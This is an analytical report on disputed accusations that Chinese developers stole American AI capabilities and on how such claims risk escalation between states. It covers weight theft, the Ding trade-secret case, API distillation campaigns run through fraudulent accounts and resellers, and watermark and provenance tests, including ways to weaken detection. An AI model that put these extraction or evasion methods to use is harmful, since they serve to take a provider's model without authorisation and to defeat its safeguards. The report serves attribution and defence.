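# Disputed claims of AI model theft and the risk of escalation between states

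## How AI capabilities can be taken, and what it means to attribute the taking

AI capability theft means taking an AI system's abilities without permission, by copying its files, taking the secrets behind it or training a competing system on its outputs. American companies and officials have repeatedly accused Chinese developers of it since 2025, and the developers and the Chinese government have denied it. Part of the dispute is over what counts as theft. Almost everyone would call breaking into a company's servers theft, but training one AI system on another's outputs is also common in the industry, and whether it is theft depends on who does it, how and for what purpose.

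### Models, weights and APIs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model's predictions fit a vast body of text and its answers serve their purposes. The architecture, which takes far less information to describe, determines how the program combines the weights. RAND (2024), an American research institute, estimated that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

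Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. Most customers instead use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions to the developer's servers and receive answers without getting the weights. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, so no one needs to steal them.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once. According to RAND, the thief then needs only enough computing power to run it, which costs little compared with training, and the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply, and the thief can retrain the model for other purposes.

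A victim has the best chance of finding a trace of the theft while the weights are being copied. A two-terabyte file takes almost two days to send over a 100-megabit line, and a company that keeps its weights on a few monitored machines has a fair chance of noticing. Afterwards the thief can run the model offline, where the victim cannot observe it. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing Meta and the French company Mistral. Both leaks became known because the files appeared on the open internet. A government that wanted the weights for its own use would have no reason to post them.

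### Insiders and trade secrets

Much of what makes a model good is knowledge held outside its weights, such as training methods, design choices and ways of cleaning data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights". It is very valuable: from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences that an engineer can remember or a stranger can overhear.

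Stealing a training technique gives the taker something different from stealing a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. Only a taker with the chips, data and engineers to use the technique would gain this advantage.

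The traces left behind vary just as widely. Some insights show in a product's behaviour, while others, such as a subtle training trick, leave no sign an outsider could find. Rivals also discover the same things independently, sometimes within weeks, so finding a familiar technique in a competitor's model proves little. Investigators can instead hope for a record of the taking itself. Toner (2026), the head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a Senate committee that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and extracted details of how the company develops its technology.

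The best-documented insider case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights. During the same period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then setting up another, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His uploads, his downloads shortly before he resigned and his promises to investors gave prosecutors evidence that few thefts of know-how leave.

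### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, developers train one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The term once referred more narrowly to training the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible output. Today, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, it usually means collecting a stronger model's outputs through an API and training a weaker model to predict them.

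A model can gain capabilities from another model's outputs with little data and computing. In an academic experiment, *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) paired 1,000 hard questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with worked solutions from a Google model, Gemini Thinking Experimental. They then trained an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on these examples, adjusting its weights so that it gave a higher probability to each successive token (a word or fragment of one) in Gemini's solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On a 30-problem American mathematics competition, the Alibaba model solved 8 problems before training and 15 afterwards, while Gemini solved 18.

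Only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions in the training set were correct. The team kept the wrong ones because it wanted the student model to learn a way of reasoning, and the student evidently had most of the mathematics already. Written reasoning also accounted for much of the benefit in other experiments. *The Distillation Game (2026)* describes training a very small model on grade-school word problems. Training on questions and final answers alone raised its score from under 1% to about 3%, while adding the written reasoning of commercial models raised it to 52 to 55%. On harder competition problems, where the model had little ability to build on, the reasoning added little, with scores of 12 to 16% compared with 11% without it.

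Distillation is often legitimate. Google distils its large Gemini models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Toner notes that the industry largely accepts academic distillation as long as it does not produce a commercial competitor. Unauthorised distillation breaks the provider's terms or relies on concealed access. It gives the taker training data and can shorten some stages of development, but Toner stresses that it cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

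Distillation leaves records with the provider because the taker has to query the teacher model. Anthropic relied on such records when it said in February 2026 that three Chinese firms had harvested answers from its Claude models. The student model may also show traces of the teacher, such as similar turns of phrase or a habit of giving the teacher's name as its own.

### What an attribution has to settle

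Attribution means deciding who did something. For AI capabilities it comes down to five questions, and strong evidence on one may be no evidence at all on the next:

- Did the taking happen? A burst of unusual queries might come from a research project or a company testing products, and a rival's new technique might be its own discovery.
- Through which accounts? This covers customer accounts on an API and also an employee's login or an intruder's point of entry.
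- Which organisation was behind them? An account holder may be acting alone, for an employer or for a paying client.
- What role did a state play? A government may order a theft, pay for it, tolerate it, profit from it later or know nothing about it.
- How much did the taking contribute to the rival's abilities? The answer requires a comparison with what the rival would have achieved anyway.

The Ding case shows that theft can be proved in court while the link to a state remains in dispute. Investigators had a named suspect, his cloud account and his dealings with two companies. To link him to the state, the Justice Department pointed to his application for a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure, and to evidence that he meant to benefit two state-controlled entities. In January 2026,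 after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft verdict and threw out the espionage counts. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Chhabria found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. He later sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. The court did not have to decide whether the documents contributed to anyone's AI capabilities, because neither offence requires proof that anyone built anything with them.

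The question accusers skip most often is how much the taking contributed to the rival's progress. Showing that a rival took capabilities does not show that this is how it caught up, which needs separate evidence. Muennighoff and colleagues could measure the effect of distillation because they had the student model before training and tested it again afterwards. When the student belongs to a commercial rival, only the rival has the earlier version. The provider can count the rival's queries, but that count is a poor measure of how much the student improved. Muennighoff's team collected solutions to some 59,000 questions before selecting 1,000 for training, and training on the full set brought no substantial further gain. The provider's logs would have shown almost sixty times as many solutions as the team needed for most of the improvement.

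Most specialists who have considered the question think distillation contributes much less than the accusations imply. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, places its main use early in refinement, when a developer shows a model up to about a million good answers to start it reasoning in a new field. The long rounds of reinforcement learning that follow, in which the model improves by trial and reward, account for a growing share of its final performance. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers can now use good open-weight models instead of American APIs. The blogger Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that frontier outputs are an efficient way to get reasoning started but denies that Chinese progress would slow much without them. Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models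 and clearly benefit from it, but says public information does not show how much. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep pace.

These judgements rest on knowledge of how developers build models, since none of the three has inside access to a Chinese laboratory, but they fit the experiments. Distillation produces its largest gains when the student model lacks one particular skill, and a developer near the frontier has fewer such gaps to fill. Distillation could still contribute a lot where American models are far ahead, as Lambert thinks they are in research-level physics. Whether it did has to be argued separately for each model, as in the 2026 dispute over whether Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, owed its abilities to Anthropic's Claude Fable.

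How much a theft contributed to the taker's capabilities also depends on what was taken. Someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished model, so proof of copying nearly settles the question. The contribution of stolen know-how is the hardest to assess, because it depends on the taker's own resources and on how soon the taker would have found the same thing unaided.

### Escalation and misperception

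Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, as at least one party sees it. Scholars of conflict commonly distinguish three kinds, as does a study whose abstract appeared in Small Wars Journal. Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly intensifies or widens a conflict to gain an advantage or avoid losing. It is inadvertent when a government acts intentionally but doesn't realise that the other side will see the act as escalation. It is accidental when it results from something nobody in charge intended, such as a technical fault or a subordinate's unauthorised act. Sanctions on a company are a deliberate step, but they may also be an inadvertent escalation if the other government sees them as the start of a campaign against its whole technology sector.

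HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, distinguishes vertical escalation, a rise in intensity, from horizontal escalation, a spread into other places, times or domains. In October 2026 the US State Department moved the Ding affair from the courts into foreign policy by sanctioning his start-up, an incubator that had given it seed money and three entities linked to the incubator. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the department said it sanctioned the start-up because it had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. That charge does not depend on the link to the Chinese state that the judge had found unproven.

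Misperception, a mistaken belief about what another party has done, can do or intends, contributes to these disputes. A victim may mistake a company's commercial shortcut for a state programme, and the accused government may mistake a company's honest complaint for a pretext.

A government that is wrong about the state's role in a theft can punish another government for something it neither ordered nor knew of, and the second government, seeing an unprovoked attack, has reason to retaliate. Exaggerating how much the theft contributed causes other problems. Officials who believe that a rival's progress rests on theft will expect it to stall once they cut off access, and may turn to harsher measures when it does not. Toner warned the senators against making policy on that belief. The rival knows how much of the work was its own, so it has reason to doubt that the accuser is acting in good faith.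 After the October sanctions, China's commerce ministry credited the country's AI progress to long-term research, said it had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets and promised unspecified "necessary measures". HCSS observes that once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself, whatever the original stakes. War is unlikely. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis but that truly inadvertent wars are rare. Sanctions, counter-sanctions and the loss of cooperation on other matters are much more likely, and a government can cause them by misjudging what a company did.

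## What the victim can see: accounts, proxies and query logs

A company that suspects a rival of distilling its model starts with its own records. Every API request passes through the company's servers, so it can log the question, the answer, the time, the network address, and the account and its payment details. It therefore knows which answers it gave out, but it has to infer who received them and cannot see what the recipient did with them.

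### From traffic to a named company

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, is the most detailed public example of such an inference. The company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The pattern of the questions first raises suspicion. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill, look more like someone collecting training data. Some requests are odd even on their own. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind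 a finished answer. Others, it says, had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, or produce censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders.

Analysts then look for accounts that act together. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and concluded that someone was spreading the work across accounts to do more of it and avoid notice. Such links suggest that one operator runs many accounts, but they don't identify the operator.

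To identify who is behind the accounts, the provider needs to connect them to something outside its own logs. Network addresses may lead to a company's infrastructure, and another provider may have seen the same actors on its platform. Anthropic used both kinds of evidence, along with "request metadata", the technical information that accompanies a request. It also compared the timing of one campaign with the suspect's product plans. The table lists its allegations against each company.

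| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe rewrites | Metadata that led to specific researchers at the company |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
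| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use, coordination of several tools | Metadata, infrastructure and timing against the company's public roadmap |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for nearly four-fifths. The published grounds for attribution are weaker for MiniMax than for the other two, because Anthropic connected the DeepSeek and Moonshot accounts to individual people but mentioned no individuals in MiniMax's case.

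Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign in progress, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, the campaign's operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. This switch is limited evidence, because many ordinary customers also move to a new model as soon as it appears. The match between the traffic's timing and MiniMax's roadmap is stronger evidence, though a company that was only testing a competitor's product before its own launch might keep a similar schedule. The match would be more convincing if Anthropic had predicted the launch from the traffic, but it did not claim to have done so.

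### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, in a memo to the House select committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told the committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked where the requests came from. It also said that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and it described networks of unauthorised resellers. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since early 2025, when it and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained its data improperly. OpenAI's evidence links the activity to DeepSeek through individual employees, as Anthropic's does for DeepSeek and Moonshot. Automatic collection is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary customers' software also collects outputs automatically.

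Google published its findings on the same day as OpenAI's memo and accused nobody by name. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows to users only in summary. One instruction told Gemini to reason in the same language as the user's question. A user who wanted to follow the reasoning in Korean or Arabic might ask for the same thing. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the campaign was an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and said that its systems had recognised the attack in real time. It attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies "all over the world".

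Google's account of distillation mentions no Chinese firm, but two witnesses told Congress that Google had attributed attacks to Chinese firms. In written testimony to the House select committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood cited the Google report and listed Google among the American companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks. Toner, who is careful elsewhere about what the evidence supports, told senators that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released information about attacks by Chinese firms. Of those three companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic had attributed attacks to Chinese firms.

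### The accusation against Alibaba

In a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of a distillation campaign against Claude. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, puts the alleged campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is nearly three-quarters more exchanges than in the three February campaigns combined. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of it as "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date", and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the operators targeted software engineering and multi-step reasoning. Alibaba did not immediately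 respond to Reuters.

If every account had been active throughout, each would have averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a programmer working with Claude could exceed in a morning. A provider can therefore detect such a campaign only by grouping thousands of accounts and treating them as one customer, and the campaign's reported size depends on which accounts the provider decides to include.

The word "affiliated" is also ambiguous. It could cover Alibaba's own engineers, a contractor or a data supplier, and the company would bear a different degree of responsibility in each case.

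### Where the inference can fail

Resellers are the biggest difficulty. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so these customers buy it from intermediaries, sometimes called "transfer stations", which hold many accounts and pass requests along. An engineer in Shanghai who only wants help with a program has to use the same kind of concealed route as a laboratory collecting training data. Both breach Anthropic's terms, so a breach alone does not show which kind of customer sent the requests.

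Anthropic acknowledges that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. It does not say whether those accounts are among the 24,000 in its headline figure. If they are, more than four-fifths of the "fraudulent accounts" belonged to a reseller, and some of their traffic came from people with no connection to the three laboratories. Anthropic would then have had to separate the distillation exchanges from the rest, one by one or in batches, and the accuracy of its totals would depend on that sorting, which it has not explained.

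A reseller also weakens the evidence that ties accounts together. When a reseller opens the accounts, the shared payment method, network address and traffic timing may be the reseller's and so identify it rather than the client. To identify the client, the provider needs evidence specific to the request, such as metadata that points to a named researcher. This is why Anthropic's claim to have traced individuals carries more weight than its account totals.

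An intermediary that relays requests to Claude can read both the requests and the answers, and it could save them and sell them as training data. A developer might then train a model on millions of Claude's answers without opening an account or sending a question. The provider's logs would show the intermediary's traffic, and if the developer's model later resembled Claude, the provider might conclude that the developer had sent the requests. The developer would have used Claude's answers, but it would have got them as training data that the intermediary had sold. The logs also wouldn't show whether the developer knew where the data came from.

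Heavy use for ordinary purposes can also look like distillation. A company that sells a data-analysis product may put the same instructions before every customer's question, producing the repetitive, narrowly focused prompts that Anthropic treats as a warning sign. Developers comparing their own model with a competitor's send the rival model large batches of test questions, often in coding and reasoning, and may ask a strong model to grade the results. Toner warns that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity and hinder normal commercial customers. Fortune (2026), reporting on Anthropic's February accusations, raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

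Evaluation can account for test questions and grading, but an evaluator would have little reason to ask a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers in bulk, from accounts that hide their connection to one another. A reseller's mixed traffic could inflate the total, but it would not explain metadata that leads to a laboratory's own researchers. If Anthropic's description of its evidence is accurate, the claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot staff used Claude to generate training data is quite strong. The exact number of exchanges is less certain, and so is the claim that a company's management planned the campaign. The volume supports the claim about management a little, since few engineers would pay for millions of exchanges themselves.

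### Checking an accuser's logs

The public has to take Anthropic's description on trust. The company said it had published its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a list of the kinds of evidence it held, a sample prompt that approximated the real ones and a statement of "high confidence". It released no addresses, account records or actual requests, so an accused company has nothing specific to rebut. Only the provider, and sometimes the cloud company that hosts the model, holds the logs. Even the governments behind a joint advisory in September 2026 would depend on the companies for this part of the evidence.

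The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse and want policy changes from the government they are informing. Bloomberg's report noted that free Chinese models threaten American companies that charge for theirs. In February Anthropic argued that people were wrong to take the Chinese firms' rapid progress as evidence that restrictions on chip exports were failing. It said much of that progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models, so distillation strengthened the case for the restrictions, which Anthropic had long supported. Fox News, which says it obtained the report first, also presented distillation as a way around the controls. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, notes that the June letter asked Congress to limit China's access to advanced American computing power and to clarify antitrust law so that laboratories could share information about distillation.

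Commercial interest can also discourage a company from accusing a rival. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune, linked the Alibaba affair to investors' question of whether a leading AI company can defend its lead, ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Announcing that a rival had extracted a product's abilities through 28.8 million exchanges might not reassure those investors. Google had much the same commercial interest as the others and still named no one.

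OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek supports Anthropic's because the two companies keep separate logs, but the support would be stronger if they had worked in isolation. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, and says that in some cases partners who had observed the same actors corroborated its attributions. If one company wrongly labels a network as DeepSeek's and shares the label, another may find the same network in its own traffic and appear to confirm the mistake.

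Anthropic gave no reason in its February statement for keeping the logs private, but a provider has at least two good ones. Logs contain customers' conversations, and where a proxy has mixed its clients' requests together, publishing a suspect's requests could expose people who had only bought access to a chatbot. Publishing the details that identified a researcher would also show other operators what to hide. An independent check would still be possible. Toner, discussing the results of safety tests, describes auditors who work on a company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. An auditor could examine a sample of logs on similar terms and report whether they support the attribution, without publishing any of them.

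### When the thief takes files

Theft of weights or documents happens inside the victim's own systems, so it leaves different evidence from distillation. Investigators can establish which login opened a file, where the copy went and what software an intruder left behind. Authorised customers have no legitimate reason to copy confidential files to a private account, so the innocent explanations that complicate distillation cases mostly don't apply. But the victim is less certain to have a record, because a skilled intruder may be able to avoid or erase the logs.

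The best-documented recent cases involve data and know-how. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. According to Toner, hackers took four terabytes of data in April 2026 from Mercor, a major supplier of training data to American AI companies, and much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. Such a breach is another way a developer could obtain an American laboratory's training material without anything unusual appearing in the laboratory's own logs.

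The prosecution of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, shows what evidence of this quality can establish in court. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that Google detected the copying itself, reported it and testified at the trial. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) recounts that prosecutors first cited more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chip designs, its systems built on graphics processors and a custom network card, and the Justice Department sorted the material into seven categories of trade secret. According to Reuters, Google meant some of the chip blueprints to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia. Jurors could see what Ding had copied, when and to which account,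 and his lawyers could challenge all of it. No court has examined the logs behind the distillation accusations in that way.

The same evidence still did not implicate the Chinese state. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) reports that Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because nothing at the trial connected the people Ding worked with in China to the government or suggested that he meant to hand trade secrets to officials. In the judge's view, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023, months after he finished uploading the files. A provider that has only an account name and a network address has much less evidence than Ding's prosecutors had.

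The sentence was light for a case the Justice Department had presented as a matter of national security. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received 12 months minus a day, two years of supervised release and an order to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He was also fined $25,000 according to Business Today, or $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

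Some accounts of the case still reported the espionage verdict after the judge had reversed it. In October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up and its backers under a 2023 law against significant theft of trade secrets, which bars Americans from buying significant amounts of the sanctioned entities' shares or debt. Two months after the judge threw out the espionage part of the verdict, China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that a jury had convicted Ding in January of commercial espionage for China. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

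## What the suspect model can show: fingerprints, watermarks and provenance tests

A provider cannot tell from its logs what a recipient did with the answers, so that evidence has to come from the recipient's own model. Outsiders can often examine it, because the accused Chinese developers sell access to their models and publish the weights of many. Researchers have built several provenance tests, which use statistics to estimate whether one model was derived from another or trained on its outputs. Most of these tests date from 2025 and 2026. Every experiment described here used suspect models far smaller than the commercial ones in dispute.

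### How a provenance test works

The tester starts by assuming that the developer trained the suspect model independently of the accuser's. This innocent explanation, which the test tries to rule out, is called the null hypothesis. The tester then measures some resemblance between the two models and calculates a p-value, the probability of finding a resemblance at least that strong if the null hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.01 means that about one in a hundred independently trained models would resemble the accuser's at least this closely. The chance that this particular suspect is innocent also depends on factors outside the test, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that chance is 1%.

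The tester sets a threshold and flags any model whose p-value falls below it. The false positive rate is the share of independent models that the test flags, and the true positive rate is the share of derived models that it flags. A higher threshold raises both rates, so researchers usually report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%.

It is hard to know how closely an innocent model would resemble the provider's. A provider that has marked its outputs with a secret pattern can calculate this, because an independent model could match the pattern only by luck. Without such a pattern, the tester has to estimate it from other models, which may not be a fair comparison.

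### Marks in the teacher's outputs

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. The best-known kind divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. A secret key and the preceding few tokens determine which tokens are green, so the division changes at every step and looks random to anyone without the key. The provider makes green tokens a little more likely to be chosen. If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text contains about 50% green tokens and marked text contains more.

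A student model trained on marked text acquires a weaker form of the same preference. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use this to test for distillation. They give the suspect *n* passages, each ending in a different pair of tokens, and measure the average probability that the suspect's next token is green. With open weights they can read the probabilities, and with an API they sample one token per passage and count the green ones. An independent model should average close to one half. If the average is *g*, the p-value is at most exp(−2*n*(*g* − 0.5)²). An average of 52% green would be weak evidence over 1,000 passages, where this bound is 0.45, but over 10,000 passages the bound falls to 0.0003.

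Xu and colleagues also propose a better way to place the mark. The standard method boosts every green token equally, including tokens that the student would almost never write and so hardly learns from. Xu and colleagues use a small "proxy" model to stand in for the unknown student. They adjust each token by *q* × (1 − *L*) if it is green and by −*q* × *L* if it is red, where *q* is the probability the proxy gives the token and *L* is the total probability it gives to green tokens. Likely green tokens get the largest boost, and unlikely tokens hardly change. The formula approximates how much training on each token would increase the student's later preference for green.

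In the main trial of a new watermarking method, a teacher model with 7 billion weights wrote solutions to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, and a student model with 3 billion weights trained on them. The researchers ran 100 trials with the new method, 100 with the standard red-and-green method and 100 with unmarked solutions. They set the two watermarks to reduce the teacher's accuracy by almost the same amount, so that it solved 67% of problems with one and 66% with the other. In the hardest and most realistic condition, the tester could sample the student's text but did not have its training data, and the student came from a different model family than the proxy. The new method caught 55% of the marked students in this condition and the standard method caught 24%. Neither flagged any of the 100 unmarked students, but with so few, the real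 false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Marking this heavily makes the product worse. With gentler marking, the same teacher solved about 80% of the problems, and few companies would give up 13 points of accuracy in every customer's answers. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the answers sent to accounts they already suspect. The developer's training data would then probably mix marked and unmarked answers, and the signal weakens as the marked share falls.

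### A watermark already in use

Commercial watermarks avoid this loss by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally picks among them with a random number. Claude instead uses a secret key and the preceding few words to choose. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a long passage matches the choices the key would produce.

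Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. It would be an imperfect tool against distillation. The mark is sparse wherever only one answer is right, which includes most code, and coding was a main target of the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax and Alibaba. Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026, too late to mark the exchanges behind its February and June accusations. The watermark now covers all the models listed in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, including several older ones, although some of the older models may not carry it reliably if the customer changes the settings that control randomness. Regulators, law enforcement, journalists and independent researchers, among others, can apply to use Anthropic's detector.

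That detector checks text. Finding the mark in a model trained on the text is harder, and Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, a study from Meta, developed a method that needs only the suspect's answers. It works by comparing the provider's real key with 999 decoy keys that the provider never used:

1. The tester chooses a subject, such as mathematics, and collects the suspect's answers to 1,900 questions.
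2. The tester has the teacher answer 512 other questions 1,000 times over, once under the real key and once under each decoy.
3. A small, unrelated "probe" model processes each set of answers. For each set, the tester calculates the gradient, the direction in which the probe's weights would have to move to make that text more likely.
4. The tester removes the directions that ordinary models have in common, estimated from 43 public models, because these reflect the subject and the format of the answers.
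5. The tester ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining directions match the suspect's. The p-value is the share of keys that match at least as well as the real one, so the lowest possible value is 0.001.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models of 24 designs on watermarked mathematical reasoning. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their method detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The previous best method, which counts the tokens that the watermark favours, detected 29% and 1.3%. They also tested SynthID, the type of watermark that Claude uses, on 50 students. When it depended on three preceding tokens, their method detected 96% at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 8% for the older method.

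Several things can hide the mark. With the three-token version, the method did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training answers carried the watermark, and it caught more than 90% of students only when at least three-quarters did. Slight compression and further reinforcement learning made almost no difference, but further training on a different set of unmarked reasoning examples cut detection to 3% or less at the 1% level. A tester with the weights and the original training answers could still find the mark in the weights, but the student's text no longer showed it. Students that had learned mathematics from the teacher mostly went undetected when the tester asked them about code or general conversation, so a clean result in one subject does not rule out copying in another.

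Only the provider has the key, so outsiders also have to trust that it used the key honestly. A provider that chose the key after seeing the suspect's text could try thousands of keys until one fit. The p-value is valid only if the provider fixed the key beforehand, which it could demonstrate by depositing the key with a third party. That party could then run the test itself.

### Testing for distillation without a mark

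Most of the text that Chinese developers allegedly collected had no known watermark, so an accuser would need a test that works without one. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train examples of innocent and guilty models, which they call shadow models, to estimate what each kind looks like.

The experiment used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher, and the suspects and shadow models all started from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers trained 50 "distilled" shadow models on the teacher's written reasoning and 50 "independent" ones on reference answers, giving each a random half of the same 500 questions. They measured how well every model predicted the teacher's reasoning, for example by the average probability it gave to each of the teacher's tokens. For each question, they used the two groups' usual scores to calculate how much more likely the suspect's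 score would be for a distilled model than for an independent one. They added this evidence over all 500 questions to get one total per model.

A single question was of little use, catching fewer than 10% of distilled models at a false positive rate of 5%. Total scores across questions completely separated distilled models from independent ones, and the test caught every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. The experiment could not reach a stricter level, because the p-value is based on the suspect's rank among 50 independent shadow models and cannot fall below 1/51. Rewording the teacher's reasoning before training moved the suspects' scores into the gap between the two groups, but the test still flagged them.

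Chen and Du assume that the suspect model was trained with the same procedure as the shadow models, which an outsider couldn't know. They also assume that the tester has questions from the suspect's training data, taken from the provider's logs. The test could therefore help check the logs. If a provider wrongly attributes a reseller's traffic to a laboratory, the test should find no sign that the laboratory's model was trained on the answers in that traffic. A positive result would support the provider's account with evidence from a source the provider doesn't control.

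The comparison group is a bigger weakness. The independent shadow models were trained on reference answers, not on another model's reasoning. A commercial model distilled from a different teacher, or from its developer's own larger model, would probably write more like the accuser's model than these did. The experiment included no such model, so its perfect score does not show that the test can tell one teacher from another.

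### Recognising a copied model

A stolen model that the thief has adjusted only a little still answers much like the original. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test for this by having both models continue several thousand short random passages and counting how often they choose the same next token. The researchers avoid passages with an obvious continuation because any model would complete them the same way.

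Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester needs a baseline. Nikolić and colleagues compare the suspect with a set of control models that are not its source, and conclude that it derives from the accuser's model only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with every control. They tighten the significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. On more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights, the method found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derived.

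The test's reliability depends heavily on the choice of controls, the models used for comparison. With only four randomly chosen controls, more than 90% of the accusations on the more varied of the two collections were wrong. Two models built independently for the same specialised purpose, such as medical diagnosis, can resemble each other more than either resembles a general model, so a tester who used only general models as controls would mistake the resemblance for copying. Asking more questions made accusations slightly less reliable, because the test began to detect real similarities that had causes other than copying.

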